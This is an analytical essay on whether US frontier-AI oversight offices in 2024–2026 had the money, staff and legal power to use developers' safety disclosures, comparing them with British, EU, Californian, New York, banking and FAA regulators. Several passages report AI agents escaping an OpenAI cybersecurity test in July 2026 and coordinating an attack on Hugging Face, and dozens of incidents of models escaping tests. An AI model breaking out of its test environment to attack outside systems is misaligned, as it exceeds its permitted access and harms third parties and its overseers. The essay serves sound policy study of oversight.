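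Khanna's letter also quotes the July findings on Kimi K3, so the halt was not complete. CAISI may have had permission to publish on a Chinese model's hacking abilities but not on American models, or the British institute may have published the findings. By November, ABC News reported that the office had stopped publishing its research. Scale, a private company, released the DualChem results.

There is a reasonable argument for some secrecy, because a detailed report on how a model helps with a cyberattack could help an attacker. The British institute kept its biology results private in 2024, though no one had ordered it to stop publishing altogether. But the 2024 reports show that an office can leave out the dangerous details and still publish scores, methods and limits. It is also hard to see a security reason for withholding findings about censorship in a Chinese chatbot.

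The administration has also been reluctant to explain the new framework. Five Democratic senators wrote on 3 August to ask for its policy on limiting access to advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). In September the administration reached an agreement with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for documents about the testing framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration then declined to hand over key documents.

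### Reporting to the White House

The plan to move three senior officials to the White House, reported in October 2026, followed these disputes. According to Reuters, a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the office's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration made AI decisions. That month Trump also put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of coordinating AI policy across the government.

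In a November Associated Press story carried by ABC News, two former officials said staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could now alter or suppress findings to please the industry. With publication halted, outsiders would struggle to tell if that had happened. The arrangement could also help, because an alarming result would reach people who can act on it much faster than from a NIST office in Maryland.

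### Money and political decisions

CAISI received about $10 million a year throughout this period. It published its DeepSeek evaluation in May 2026 and by early June had received an order to stop publishing reports, both under the same year's appropriation. Most of the cost of an evaluation comes from running it, and writing up the results for the public adds fairly little. A shortage of money therefore cannot explain the halt. The loss of two directors that year might have slowed the reports, but it would not have led to an order to stop them.

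A lack of money better explains what the office did not do. It published joint pre-release tests of two models in 2024, relied on public test sets, and took twenty months to release a benchmark with a partner. More staff could have written private tests and run more of them at once during the short period of access, but the developers controlled how long that period lasted.

The two causes will be harder to separate in fiscal 2027. In its request for that year, NIST promises to publish twice as many reports on frontier models if Congress grants the increase. If the halt continues, Congress could grant the whole increase and the public might still see none of the reports.

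## Would full disclosure have gone unused?

Full disclosure probably would not have gone literally unused. If every frontier developer had answered every question honestly in 2024, officials would have read the answers and learned from them, but they could have tested only a small share of the companies' claims. The reports would have been somewhat useful, but much less so than they could have been.

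Nobody can directly check the claim that full disclosure would have gone unused, because the quarterly reports never began. BIS proposed its reporting rule in September 2024, and Trump revoked the executive order behind it four months later, before the rule took effect. The evidence for the claim is therefore indirect: a one-off survey, two offices' budgets and a few tests.

### The argument in steps

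1. Information about a dangerous model lowers the risk only if someone checks it and acts on it.
2. In 2024 BIS and the Institute, the offices responsible, could do little of either.
3. So fuller disclosure by the companies would have changed little.

The full argument is a reconstruction. Several authors have argued for parts of it, mostly about AI regulation in general, but nobody seems to have made the whole argument about the Commerce Department.

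Guha and colleagues come closest to the first step when they write that the success of any scheme for regulating AI will "depend critically on regulatory capacity", and that reports to a government help most clearly when they feed into a decision it has to make. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) takes up their point that disclosure rules can be easy to adopt and still protect no one. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that regulators can't audit AI companies without good evaluations of their own, and that the United States in particular has to build that ability. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) makes a similar criticism of a state law.

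People were already worried about the second step in January 2024. Government Executive's *Can NIST get it all done?* (2024) reported doubts that NIST, with about 3,400 staff and just over $1.6 billion a year, could meet the demands of the order. The same month, an executive at TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, called the $10 million that two senators wanted for the Institute "inadequate", according to Axios' *AI executive order looms over underfunded agencies* (2024). But these warnings were about NIST's workload, and by themselves they don't show that reports to BIS would have been wasted.

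If the argument above is right, it weakens the case for having companies disclose more. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, Chaudhry (2024) asked BIS, on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, to expand the quarterly reports so that they reflected red-team results more accurately. By that argument, BIS would not have used the better information.

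### Unread, untested or slow?

"Changed little" could mean that nobody would have used the reports, or that officials would have learned from them without testing the claims in them. It could also mean only that officials would have used them more slowly and less thoroughly than a better-funded office would have.

It is hard to believe that nobody would have used full disclosures. In October 2024, the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) announced that companies had already told the department about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. The announcement lists this as an achievement but does not mention any use of the information, which is a little suspicious because the press release was meant to list achievements. But the Bureau of Industry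 and Security described its survey as a pilot for the rule, and it would be difficult to write that rule without reading the responses.

Some of the information would also be useful without an expert to interpret it. Under the proposed rule, a company that planned in April to start a large training run in September would have had to notify BIS in its April report. BIS could have forwarded that notice to the Institute at almost no cost. The Institute had less than two months with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. With several months' warning, it could have written its tests and booked its borrowed biologists before the model existed.

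It is much more plausible that officials would have read the reports without testing them. BIS had no staff for testing models. The Institute published tests of two models in the sixteen weeks after it announced its agreements with developers, a pace of six or seven a year. If 15 companies each released two models a year worth testing, the Institute would have tested about a fifth of them, assuming the other companies gave it access. Extrapolating from two tests is crude, but the Institute would have had to work several times faster to change the conclusion.

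This falls well short of what the White House promised. When Biden signed the order, his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, told NPR that companies "can't grade their own homework", as Texas Public Radio (2023) reported. Companies would still have evaluated most models themselves and given the government the results.

Officials would almost certainly have reviewed full disclosures slowly and superficially, but nearly any office does slower and shallower work with less money. The length of the delay matters more. A typical BIS industry study takes two to three years. At that speed, the agency would have finished its report on the January 2024 survey between January 2026 and January 2027, long after the models in it had gone out of date. BIS could surely have moved faster for a few urgent answers, but frontier models go out of date so quickly that a slow review can be almost useless.

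The evidence best supports the middle version, in which full disclosure would have told officials more, but they would mostly have had to trust the companies' claims without being able to check them.

### "Unable to implement"

BIS's budget request seems to support the strongest version of the claim. The agency told Congress that without new money it would be "unable to implement" section 4.2 for AI developers and computing clusters. If that were literally true, the reports would have gone unused because BIS would never have collected them.

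There are good reasons not to take it literally. Agencies write budget requests to win money, and an agency that told Congress it could manage without an increase would be unlikely to get one. BIS had also run its pilot survey without any of the increase, two months before the White House sent the request to Congress.

In the companion line about cloud companies, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left open the possibility of moving staff from other work. The line about developers has no such qualification, and a reader who saw only that line might conclude that BIS had considered moving staff and ruled it out.

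Each line comes with a matching sentence about what BIS would do if it got the money. Those two sentences are also identical, except that the one about cloud companies ends with a clause about not reducing support for other work. Somebody probably wrote one template for both requests and dropped that clause from one of them, so the missing words are not good evidence of a considered judgement.

The small size of the request supports the same conclusion. BIS wanted three people for the developer reports, in a division with 218 positions. In fiscal 2023 that division had 27 fewer full-time equivalents than positions. Its leaders could have found three people for the reports if they had cared enough, but that would have left fewer for licences or tariffs.

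However, most of the money was for outside services, and moving staff would not have replaced those. A transfer would not have made licensing officers experts on biological red-teaming, and the division's engineers would have been more help with computing clusters than with models.

The word "implement" covers both collecting reports and analysing them. The sentence is misleading about collection, since BIS had shown that it could send out a compulsory questionnaire and get answers. It is fairly believable about analysis, which is mainly what the $5.6 million would have paid for. The request calls this "recurring analysis", and nothing in the public record shows that BIS could have done much of it with the staff it had.

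### A handful of companies

One objection is that the job was small, because BIS expected at most 15 companies to report. Bullock thought the rule would require little of them beyond sending "an e-mail or two" every few months. Even two analysts could have read everything that came in.

This is a good objection to the claim that nobody would have read the reports, but it doesn't help much with testing. One report can contain a claim about biological weapons that takes a team weeks to check, even if only 15 companies are reporting. But with so few companies, BIS could have gone from very weak to fairly competent by adding perhaps seven or eight specialists, whereas an agency that has to inspect thousands of factories needs a very large staff.

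The workload also depended on the final rule. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked BIS to require reports twice a year instead of quarterly and to give companies longer to answer questions. Others wanted more reports. *Response to BIS RFC on establishment of reporting requirements*, a comment from the think tank IAPS, recommended that BIS be able to request extra reports between quarters in case of a sudden breakthrough, and that it let individual employees and third parties report voluntarily.

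More disclosure would normally burden an office with too few readers, but reports from employees might be an exception. Suppose a company reports that its red team found no serious danger. An analyst with no background in biology may not think to ask how long the testers tried. If an employee then writes to BIS that the team stopped after an afternoon because the release date was close, the analyst can see the problem without that background. Chaudhry also wanted a confidential channel for workers. So the argument that more disclosure would have changed little is weakest for disclosures that help a non-expert know what to doubt.

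### Experts elsewhere in the government

The limits of two offices do not show that full disclosure would have gone unused, because other agencies also have relevant experts. The Department of Energy's laboratories employ people who understand nuclear weapons, the National Security Agency has hackers, and the National Institutes of Health have biologists. BIS could have asked them to read the parts of the disclosures they understood.

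The government had begun to arrange something like this. According to the Department of Commerce, a national security memorandum of October 2024 made the Institute the centre of the government's testing of advanced models and had it work with the defence and intelligence agencies. The following month the Institute set up its taskforce of experts from other agencies, and some specialists from those agencies helped test o1.

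I find this the most damaging objection to the argument, because it means a weak Commerce Department need not leave a report unread. A biologist who spends two days on the ten pages that matter can be more useful than a trade analyst who spends three months on all 200.

But BIS would still have needed someone who could recognise a worrying passage and knew which specialist to send it to. Specialists at other agencies may also leave, and a small office that depends on them then loses capacity even if its own budget stays flat. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was one of the agencies whose specialists had commented on the o1 test. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the Trump administration cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

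### Does anyone have to read a report for it to work?

A company that has to write down its red-team results may test more carefully because somebody might look. The first step of the argument, that information lowers risk *only* if someone checks it and acts on it, is therefore too strong.

Kolt and colleagues include this among the goals of reporting, suggesting that a duty to report safety evaluations could deter developers from racing ahead at the expense of safety and lead less careful companies to copy the better ones. Bullock notes that companies could have faced civil and criminal penalties for failing to comply with the rule, so their lawyers would have had to approve each answer without knowing how closely BIS would read it.

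Kolt and colleagues expect some of the pressure to come from outsiders who verify what the companies claim, but BIS would have kept the reports confidential. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, asked for further protection, including an exemption from freedom-of-information requests. There are sensible reasons for secrecy, but it prevents journalists, customers and rival researchers from using the reports to hold companies to account. Companies would also learn after a few quarters how carefully the government was reading their reports.

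Disclosure rules have had mixed results in other industries. One study found that hedge funds reported more accurately under such rules, but those funds had sophisticated investors reading their reports. Guha and colleagues contrast it with a study of accounting rules, which found that the benefits of disclosure were concentrated in places that had increased enforcement at the same time. They also describe a sample of American clinical trials in which almost 55 percent broke the reporting rules. Officials could impose daily fines but were reluctant to do so. AI developers reporting in confidence to an understaffed office look more like the clinical trials than the hedge funds.

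A report can also be useful years later. Suppose somebody uses a model to attack a hospital's computers in 2026, and the developer's 2024 report contains a test in which an earlier version managed a similar attack. An investigator could find that test and ask what the company did about it, even if nobody at BIS understood it in 2024. Guha and colleagues similarly point out that a register of models lets officials work out which system an incident report refers to and which developer to contact. Such records need only a filing system and a decent search function.

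Its value comes after the harm, though, and Guha and colleagues warn that incomplete disclosures can give false assurance. A developer could truthfully tell the public that it had submitted its safety results to the US government, and many people would assume that someone there had examined them. If nobody had, the submission might make the model seem safer than it was.

### Would the money have come later?

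Agencies often get a duty before they get the money for it. On this view, the weakness of 2024 was a stage that any new programme goes through. Bullock argues that collecting the reports would have let BIS build the knowledge to interpret them, and Kolt and colleagues expect better information to help policymakers get the resources they need. Brookings describes most of Biden's order as instructions to agencies to "ramp up their AI expertise", which presumes that they didn't yet have enough.

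Some in Congress seemed to see it this way. Senator Jeanne Shaheen, who chaired the subcommittee that funds the Commerce Department, told Axios in January 2024 that $10 million was "a reasonable start", because Congress was still working out what needed to be done.

Two years later, in fiscal 2026, the Institute's successor was still receiving about $10 million. Roll Call reported that in June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the office in law and authorise funding for it. By then, two and a half years after the Commerce Department created the office, Congress had still not given it a permanent legal basis or more money.

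BIS is a more encouraging case because its budget did grow. But the growth was for export enforcement, where BIS could show Congress penalties, court cases and overworked agents. Confidential reports on AI models would have given it little to show. A programme is harder to defend in a budget hearing when its successes are secret or consist of attacks that never happened.

The money for AI reports might still have come eventually. The order lasted less than fifteen months, which is about one budget cycle. But the Institute's experience suggests that a long wait was at least as likely as a short one.

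### Legal power

If BIS had been well funded, had hired the right people, and had read a report showing that a model was dangerous, what could it have done?

BIS could not have used the order to stop the release. When Biden signed it, White House officials said Congress would have to provide the missing enforcement power, Texas Public Radio reported. Ball and Frazier (2026) argue in *Kicking the Tires* that the Defense Production Act lets the government collect information, but that forcing a company to hand over a model "does not fit neatly" into any of the Act's powers. If they are right, BIS could have demanded a company's test results but not the model access needed to repeat the tests. A bigger budget would have paid for testers, but they would still have needed the company's permission to test the model.

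This makes a strong case that law was a tighter limit than money. Two things weaken it.

First, officials can act on a finding without requiring anything of the developer. Ball and Frazier suggest that if government testers found that a model nearing release was good at breaking into networks, CISA could use an existing fund to help hospitals, utilities and local governments find and fix weaknesses. Its director would first have to judge that a specific, serious incident was about to happen. Meeting that high standard would not require a new law, but the director would need someone who could explain what the model was capable of.

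Second, the government turned out to have more power than it seemed to have. According to the Brennan Center, BIS ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It relied on its power over exports of sensitive technology, not on the Defense Production Act. Less than six weeks earlier, Ball and Frazier had reviewed three statutes that might let the President impose vetting on AI models, and export-control law was not one of them. BIS already ran export controls in 2024, so it may have had a way to restrict a dangerous model even then, though it is unclear whether a court would have upheld the restriction.

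The episode also casts doubt on the argument's claim that nobody can act without first checking. BIS apparently acted because another company had told it about a possible loophole in the models' safeguards. The new process for classified testing did not exist yet. So BIS, despite its weak capacity, used its legal power to take drastic action on one piece of information. That weakness left the public, and perhaps BIS itself, with no good way to know whether the danger justified the action.

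### Finding the limit that binds

Money, legal power and disclosure were all in short supply in 2024. A useful way to test whether one of them was the binding limit is to imagine increasing it while the other two stay the same. If nothing would have changed, it was not the binding limit.

Whether full disclosure would have gone unused depends on what has gone wrong. If a model could seriously help somebody build a biological weapon, the company may have missed this because its red team didn't try hard enough, may know about the danger and release the model anyway, or may know and leave the finding out of its report.

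| What increases, alone | The company's test was too weak | The company knows and releases anyway | The company leaves the finding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Specialists spot the weak test and ask for a better one | Officials understand the danger, but can only persuade, warn and prepare | Specialists may notice a gap and inspect the records |
| Legal power | Little changes, because nobody sees a reason to use it | Officials can delay or block the release | Little changes without a tip-off |
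| Disclosure | The full test records reach BIS, where readers may miss the flaw | Little changes, because BIS already has the finding | BIS learns of the danger, and even a generalist can see that it is serious |

Each limit binds in a different column, so the argument about money is really a bet on which kind of failure was most likely.

In 2024, weak testing seems to have been the main problem. Anthropic and OpenAI both let the government test their models before release, and Anthropic later fixed flaws in its safeguards that government testers had found. No leading developer is publicly known to have released a model that year that its own tests had shown to be capable of mass harm. But the science of testing was immature, and an honest company could easily have underestimated what its own model could do. Specialists would therefore have helped more than a power to block releases or a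 longer questionnaire.

This depends on the companies' goodwill and on models that were still fairly limited, and both can change. Ball and Frazier report that British government testers found in 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, work that would take a person about 20 hours. Anthropic chose to limit access to the model. If it or a competitor had chosen not to, more analysts at BIS would have made little difference, because the main constraint would have been a lack of legal power.

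More money would also not have brought in specialists immediately. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that fixed government pay scales and slow hiring make it harder to recruit experts. The top row of the table therefore assumes money, permission to pay more than usual, and probably a year or two to hire.

The test also assumes that the order survives. Without that assumption, its result is trivial, because BIS would have had its new analysts for about three weeks and nothing would have made much difference.

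The Commerce Department could settle part of this question. BIS presumably still has the answers to its 2024 survey, and it must have some idea of who read them, whether they sent follow-up questions, and whether any other agency saw the results. It could publish this information without revealing any company's secrets. The argument that full disclosure would have gone unused is weaker than it looks if several agencies studied the answers and asked for more, but if BIS filed the answers and nobody used them, even the least plausible version of the argument was close to the truth.

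## What do other overseers show about money, legal power and the use of information?

Money appears to matter most for testing. The British AI Security Institute has no power to compel developers, but it has about eight times the American office's budget and has tested many more models. Legal power matters more once an overseer knows about a danger, but agencies with plenty of power have missed dangers or delayed acting on those they found.

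These comparisons are all imperfect because the overseers differ in much more than money and legal power, and the ones that deal with AI are very new.

### Britain's institute

ABC News's comparison implies a British budget of roughly $80 million a year. That is close to the $84 million IFP thought CAISI would need, so the British institute gives a fair idea of what the American office could have been with enough money.

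The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It cannot demand a model, order a change to one or block a release.

By the spring of 2026 the British institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT's 2025–26 annual report. The American office had perhaps twenty staff in total. The British institute opened in November 2023, so it tested about a dozen models a year. If 15 companies each released two models a year worth testing, it would test fewer than half of them at that rate, even with eight times the American office's money. DSIT does not say how thoroughly the institute tested each model, so a two-day check may count the same as a month's work.

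The money also pays for persistent testing. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times feature reprinted in The Star, describes how the institute's red team got OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model to give hacking tips after about six hours. The team sends its findings to the companies. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," said Xander Davies, who leads the team. Davies is a 25-year-old American who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco, so government pay does not put off everyone. A hundred technical colleagues and early access to new models are probably a large part of the attraction, and an office of twenty can't offer that many colleagues.

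An office with less money may also misjudge what a model can do. In July 2026 the institute warned that developers and policymakers risk underestimating a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks if they test it on a small budget, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The institute wrote that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". If a model completes an attack in 2 percent of attempts, a tester who can afford ten attempts has an 18 percent chance of seeing it succeed at least once, compared with 87 percent for a tester who can afford a hundred.

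Money didn't solve the problem of access at first. At the November 2023 summit in Britain, leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only main developer that had given the institute any such access. Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet that summer, and DSIT now says the institute has access agreements with the major frontier developers. But companies can still decide when to give access. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before the British testers had received it, as the company later told Time magazine.

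So voluntary access gradually became normal without any law requiring it, probably because companies get free expert testing. Access is still weakest when a company is in a hurry, which is also when an outside test would be most useful.

The comparison with the United States does not hold for political support. British ministers have supported their institute fairly steadily, while the American office lost two directors in 2026 and received an order to stop publishing. $80 million would not have prevented the departures or the order.

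### The European Union's AI Office

The European Union has given its overseer, the European Commission's AI Office, much more power than Britain has given its own. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must document them, and providers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. These duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

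Since then the office has had more power than Biden's order gave the Commerce Department, which could only ask questions. The office can demand documents and, where necessary, access to a model. It can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, gave these figures to a member of the European Parliament, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The member had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules, after news about Anthropic's Mythos model. The office's powers were not yet in force,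 and the EU's cybersecurity agency was relying on an offer of access from Anthropic, so Europe then depended on a developer's goodwill, as Britain did.

Forty people is about twice the staff of the whole American office, but it is still a small number for a union of 27 countries. The general-purpose rules also cover copyright and summaries of training data, so some of the other hundred people work on subjects that have little to do with dangerous models.

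Hiring was slow too. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025) reported that the office had recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024 but still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. Applications for the adviser's job had closed in December 2024. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, had taken the post, about nineteen months after that deadline. A panel of 60 independent experts had also just held its first meeting.

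The EU AI Office was still growing in August, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

It is harder to find out how the office uses the documents. During the year before enforcement, it received information from providers and held technical discussions with them about compliance, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), which suggests that someone was reading the information. According to an unconfirmed report by Forkast, the office sent formal requests to more than 30 providers on 29 August and issued no fines in its first month. Even if that is right, it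 is too early to tell whether the office can do more with the replies than check that they are complete.

The order in which the EU acted may be more instructive than its results so far. It set up its AI office in 2024 and spent two years hiring before the office could punish anyone. Biden, by contrast, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports and no money to hire staff. The drawback of the EU's approach is that frontier models changed a great deal in those two years. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply, and by then few people will be using those models.

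### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, comes closest to what Biden's order would have done. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the order. Those that also earn over $500 million a year have the most duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model.

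Large developers must send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. A large developer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

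Cal OES mainly deals with disasters and homeland security. Its cybersecurity centre runs a secure portal where developers and members of the public can file reports, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The governor's 2026–27 budget gives Cal OES $3 billion and 1,914 positions, according to the California Senate Budget Committee, but those figures cover the whole agency, including the Seismic Safety Commission, and don't show how many people read AI reports.

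The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), which summarised the bill before its final vote, gives the best indication of the cost. The state's Department of Justice expected to need $2 million a year for eight staff and some outside consultants, and said it could not absorb this without new money, which the bill did not provide. The department seems to have made this estimate for an earlier version, in which the attorney general received the incident reports. Lawmakers then changed the recipient to Cal OES, and the analysis gives no cost for that office.

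The eight staff would have been attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. This is a reasonable team for enforcing a disclosure law, but nobody on it would have been hired to test models. Cal OES has hired at least one person who knows the subject, Michael Chen, who joined from Oxford after helping write a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law.

#### What California has received

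The number of reports is not public. The law exempts the reports from public records requests, though Cal OES may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, according to the text on CounselStack. Cal OES's first anonymised summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. At a hearing in August 2026, the legislator Jacqui Irwin said that major AI companies had reported a number of incidents in recent months, according to a CalMatters transcript. She may have meant reports to the state or announcements to the press.

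One large incident fell outside the reporting duty. During an OpenAI cybersecurity test in July 2026, AI agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. KQED reported that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Under California's law, a loss of control is a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. LawAI, a legal research group, thought it "far from clear" that the hack triggered it or similar laws in New York and Illinois. The public got the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators instead.

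This is the strongest case here against treating money as the only limit. Even a hundred more analysts at Cal OES would not have got a report from OpenAI, because OpenAI did not have to file one. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it the following month (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

California still acted, using information from outside the reporting system. Its attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026) and sued the company on 16 November over what he called a lack of safeguards (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). For that he needed lawyers and a public account of what had happened, but not a laboratory. Proving the case in court may well take experts.

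People whom the state doesn't pay also read what companies publish under the law. In September the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The allegation may be wrong, but anyone can check whether a company has published a document it promised, whereas nobody outside the government could have noticed a gap in a confidential report to BIS.

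The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that California needs better ways to evaluate models and fuller information on serious incidents. On 18 November the state government proposed both, along with state standards, power to order an emergency shutdown, and limits on AI that designs its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A shutdown power would make the staffing question much more urgent, because an official would have to decide within hours whether a company's explanation was true.

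The comparison with BIS fails on one important point, access to experts. California's government has no intelligence agencies or nuclear weapons laboratories of its own (Lawrence Livermore is in the state but is a federal laboratory), so it would have to ask the federal government for the kind of experts who helped the federal institute test o1.

### New York

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives a similar job to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The duties begin on 1 January 2027, so the office has not yet received any compulsory reports, and it is too early to judge its performance.

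It will make a useful comparison with California later, since financial regulators, unlike emergency managers, are used to examining companies. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Banks and suspicious-activity reports

Since 1996, US banks have filed suspicious-activity reports with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which can fine them for failing to report. They almost never risk a penalty for reporting too much, so they report a lot. Banks filed about 163,000 of these reports in 2000 and 649,000 in 2007, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. In fiscal 2023, FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports from banks and other financial businesses, as well as 20.8 million routine reports of large cash transactions.

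FinCEN had a budget of $190 million and roughly 300 staff that year. If each had spent 1,800 hours only reading suspicious-activity reports, they would have had seven minutes per report. Two analysts at BIS working the same hours would have had 60 hours for each report BIS received.

FinCEN gives police and prosecutors a database of bank reports to search for names and accounts, rather than trying to read every report itself. In *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), GAO surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and found that about 72 percent had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018, most often to find new suspects or extend a case. Agencies searched the database for about 133,000 cases in 2018, 31 percent more than in 2014.

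GAO found in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that law enforcement had accessed only about 5 percent of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. These are routine filings, and investigators may well open suspicious-activity reports more often.

So a report nobody reads on arrival can be valuable years later, which supports the argument that BIS's files would have been worth keeping. But old bank reports are useful because a detective who has a suspect's name can find the right one in seconds. Red-team results have no equivalent search term, so to find the relevant passage in an old report on a model's biology skills, an investigator would need to know roughly what to look for, and then understand it.

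The bank reports usually describe a customer's behaviour, while an AI developer has to report faults in its own product and so has more reason to play them down.

The number of reports could become a problem for AI oversight if reporting rules widen. BIS expected at most 15 companies to report. The Governor of California's office counts dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from tests or exploited flaws in other companies' systems. If every developer had to report every such escape, including minor ones, an office of five or ten people could soon have to choose which reports to read.

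### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the money, staff and legal power that the Commerce Department lacked. It spent about $17 billion a year, employed about 45,000 people, and could refuse to certify an aircraft or ground one in service. It still approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 without understanding a system that contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

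The system, called MCAS, was software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions. It could act on a reading from a single sensor, and in both crashes that reading was wrong. Boeing first presented MCAS to the FAA as a small change to an existing system that would rarely activate. It then made the software much more powerful, and key FAA certification officials did not learn of the change. The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA "did not have a complete understanding" of Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

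US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own employees. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans, or 87 percent, to Boeing, according to the inspector general. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in 2019 that about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this system and that the FAA office overseeing them had about 45 people, or one for every 33 Boeing employees.

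The FAA's total budget was therefore a poor guide to how well it could oversee this aircraft. BIS's total staffing is a similarly poor guide, since it had 585 positions and wanted to assign three people to the AI developers' reports.

More staff in that office might have caught the change to MCAS, though Boeing made that harder. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the system. The understaffing and the deception reinforced each other, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

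The FAA's conduct between the crashes is more worrying, because by then it knew about MCAS. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that without a fix the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, a figure that a House committee made public a year later. The FAA had already sent pilots emergency instructions. It had the information, specialists and legal power to do more, but it judged that the aircraft could keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash came three months after the analysis.

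The agency judged this badly, perhaps partly because it was close to a company it worked with every day. A better-funded AI office would face the same temptation.

The comparison is imperfect because aviation has decades of accident data and agreed methods for working out how a part might fail. AI testers have neither, so an AI overseer could be as diligent as the FAA should have been and still miss the danger. Boeing also could not sell the aircraft without a certificate, and the employees who did the delegated work answered to federal rules. AI companies in the United States test their own models, but nobody delegated that job to them. In September 2026 President Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and by November his administration had not said how it would monitor the results, ABC News reported.

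### The comparison in brief

The number of specialists assigned to a product seems to be a better guide to how well an overseer uses information than its total budget or the strength of its legal powers. Seven cases are too few to prove this, and there is very little evidence so far on how New York and the EU use information.

| Overseer | Money and staff | Powers | Disclosure | Observed use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
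| US Institute and BIS, 2024 | $10M and about 20 people at the Institute; three analysts requested at BIS | BIS could compel answers; neither office had a clear power to block a release | One compulsory survey; models by agreement | Two published pre-release tests; use of the survey unknown |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80M; over 100 technical staff | None | Models by agreement | Tests of more than 30 models; companies try to fix the flaws |
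| EU AI Office | Over 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit | Since August 2026: documents, model access, fines, restrictions | Compulsory documentation | Compliance talks before August; little public since |
| California | No separate figure for AI at Cal OES | Penalties of up to $1M per violation | Public reports on models; confidential reports on incidents and internal use | First summary due January 2027; lawsuit over a hack outside the reporting duty |
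| New York | New office in the financial regulator | Penalties, from January 2027 | Begins January 2027 | None yet |
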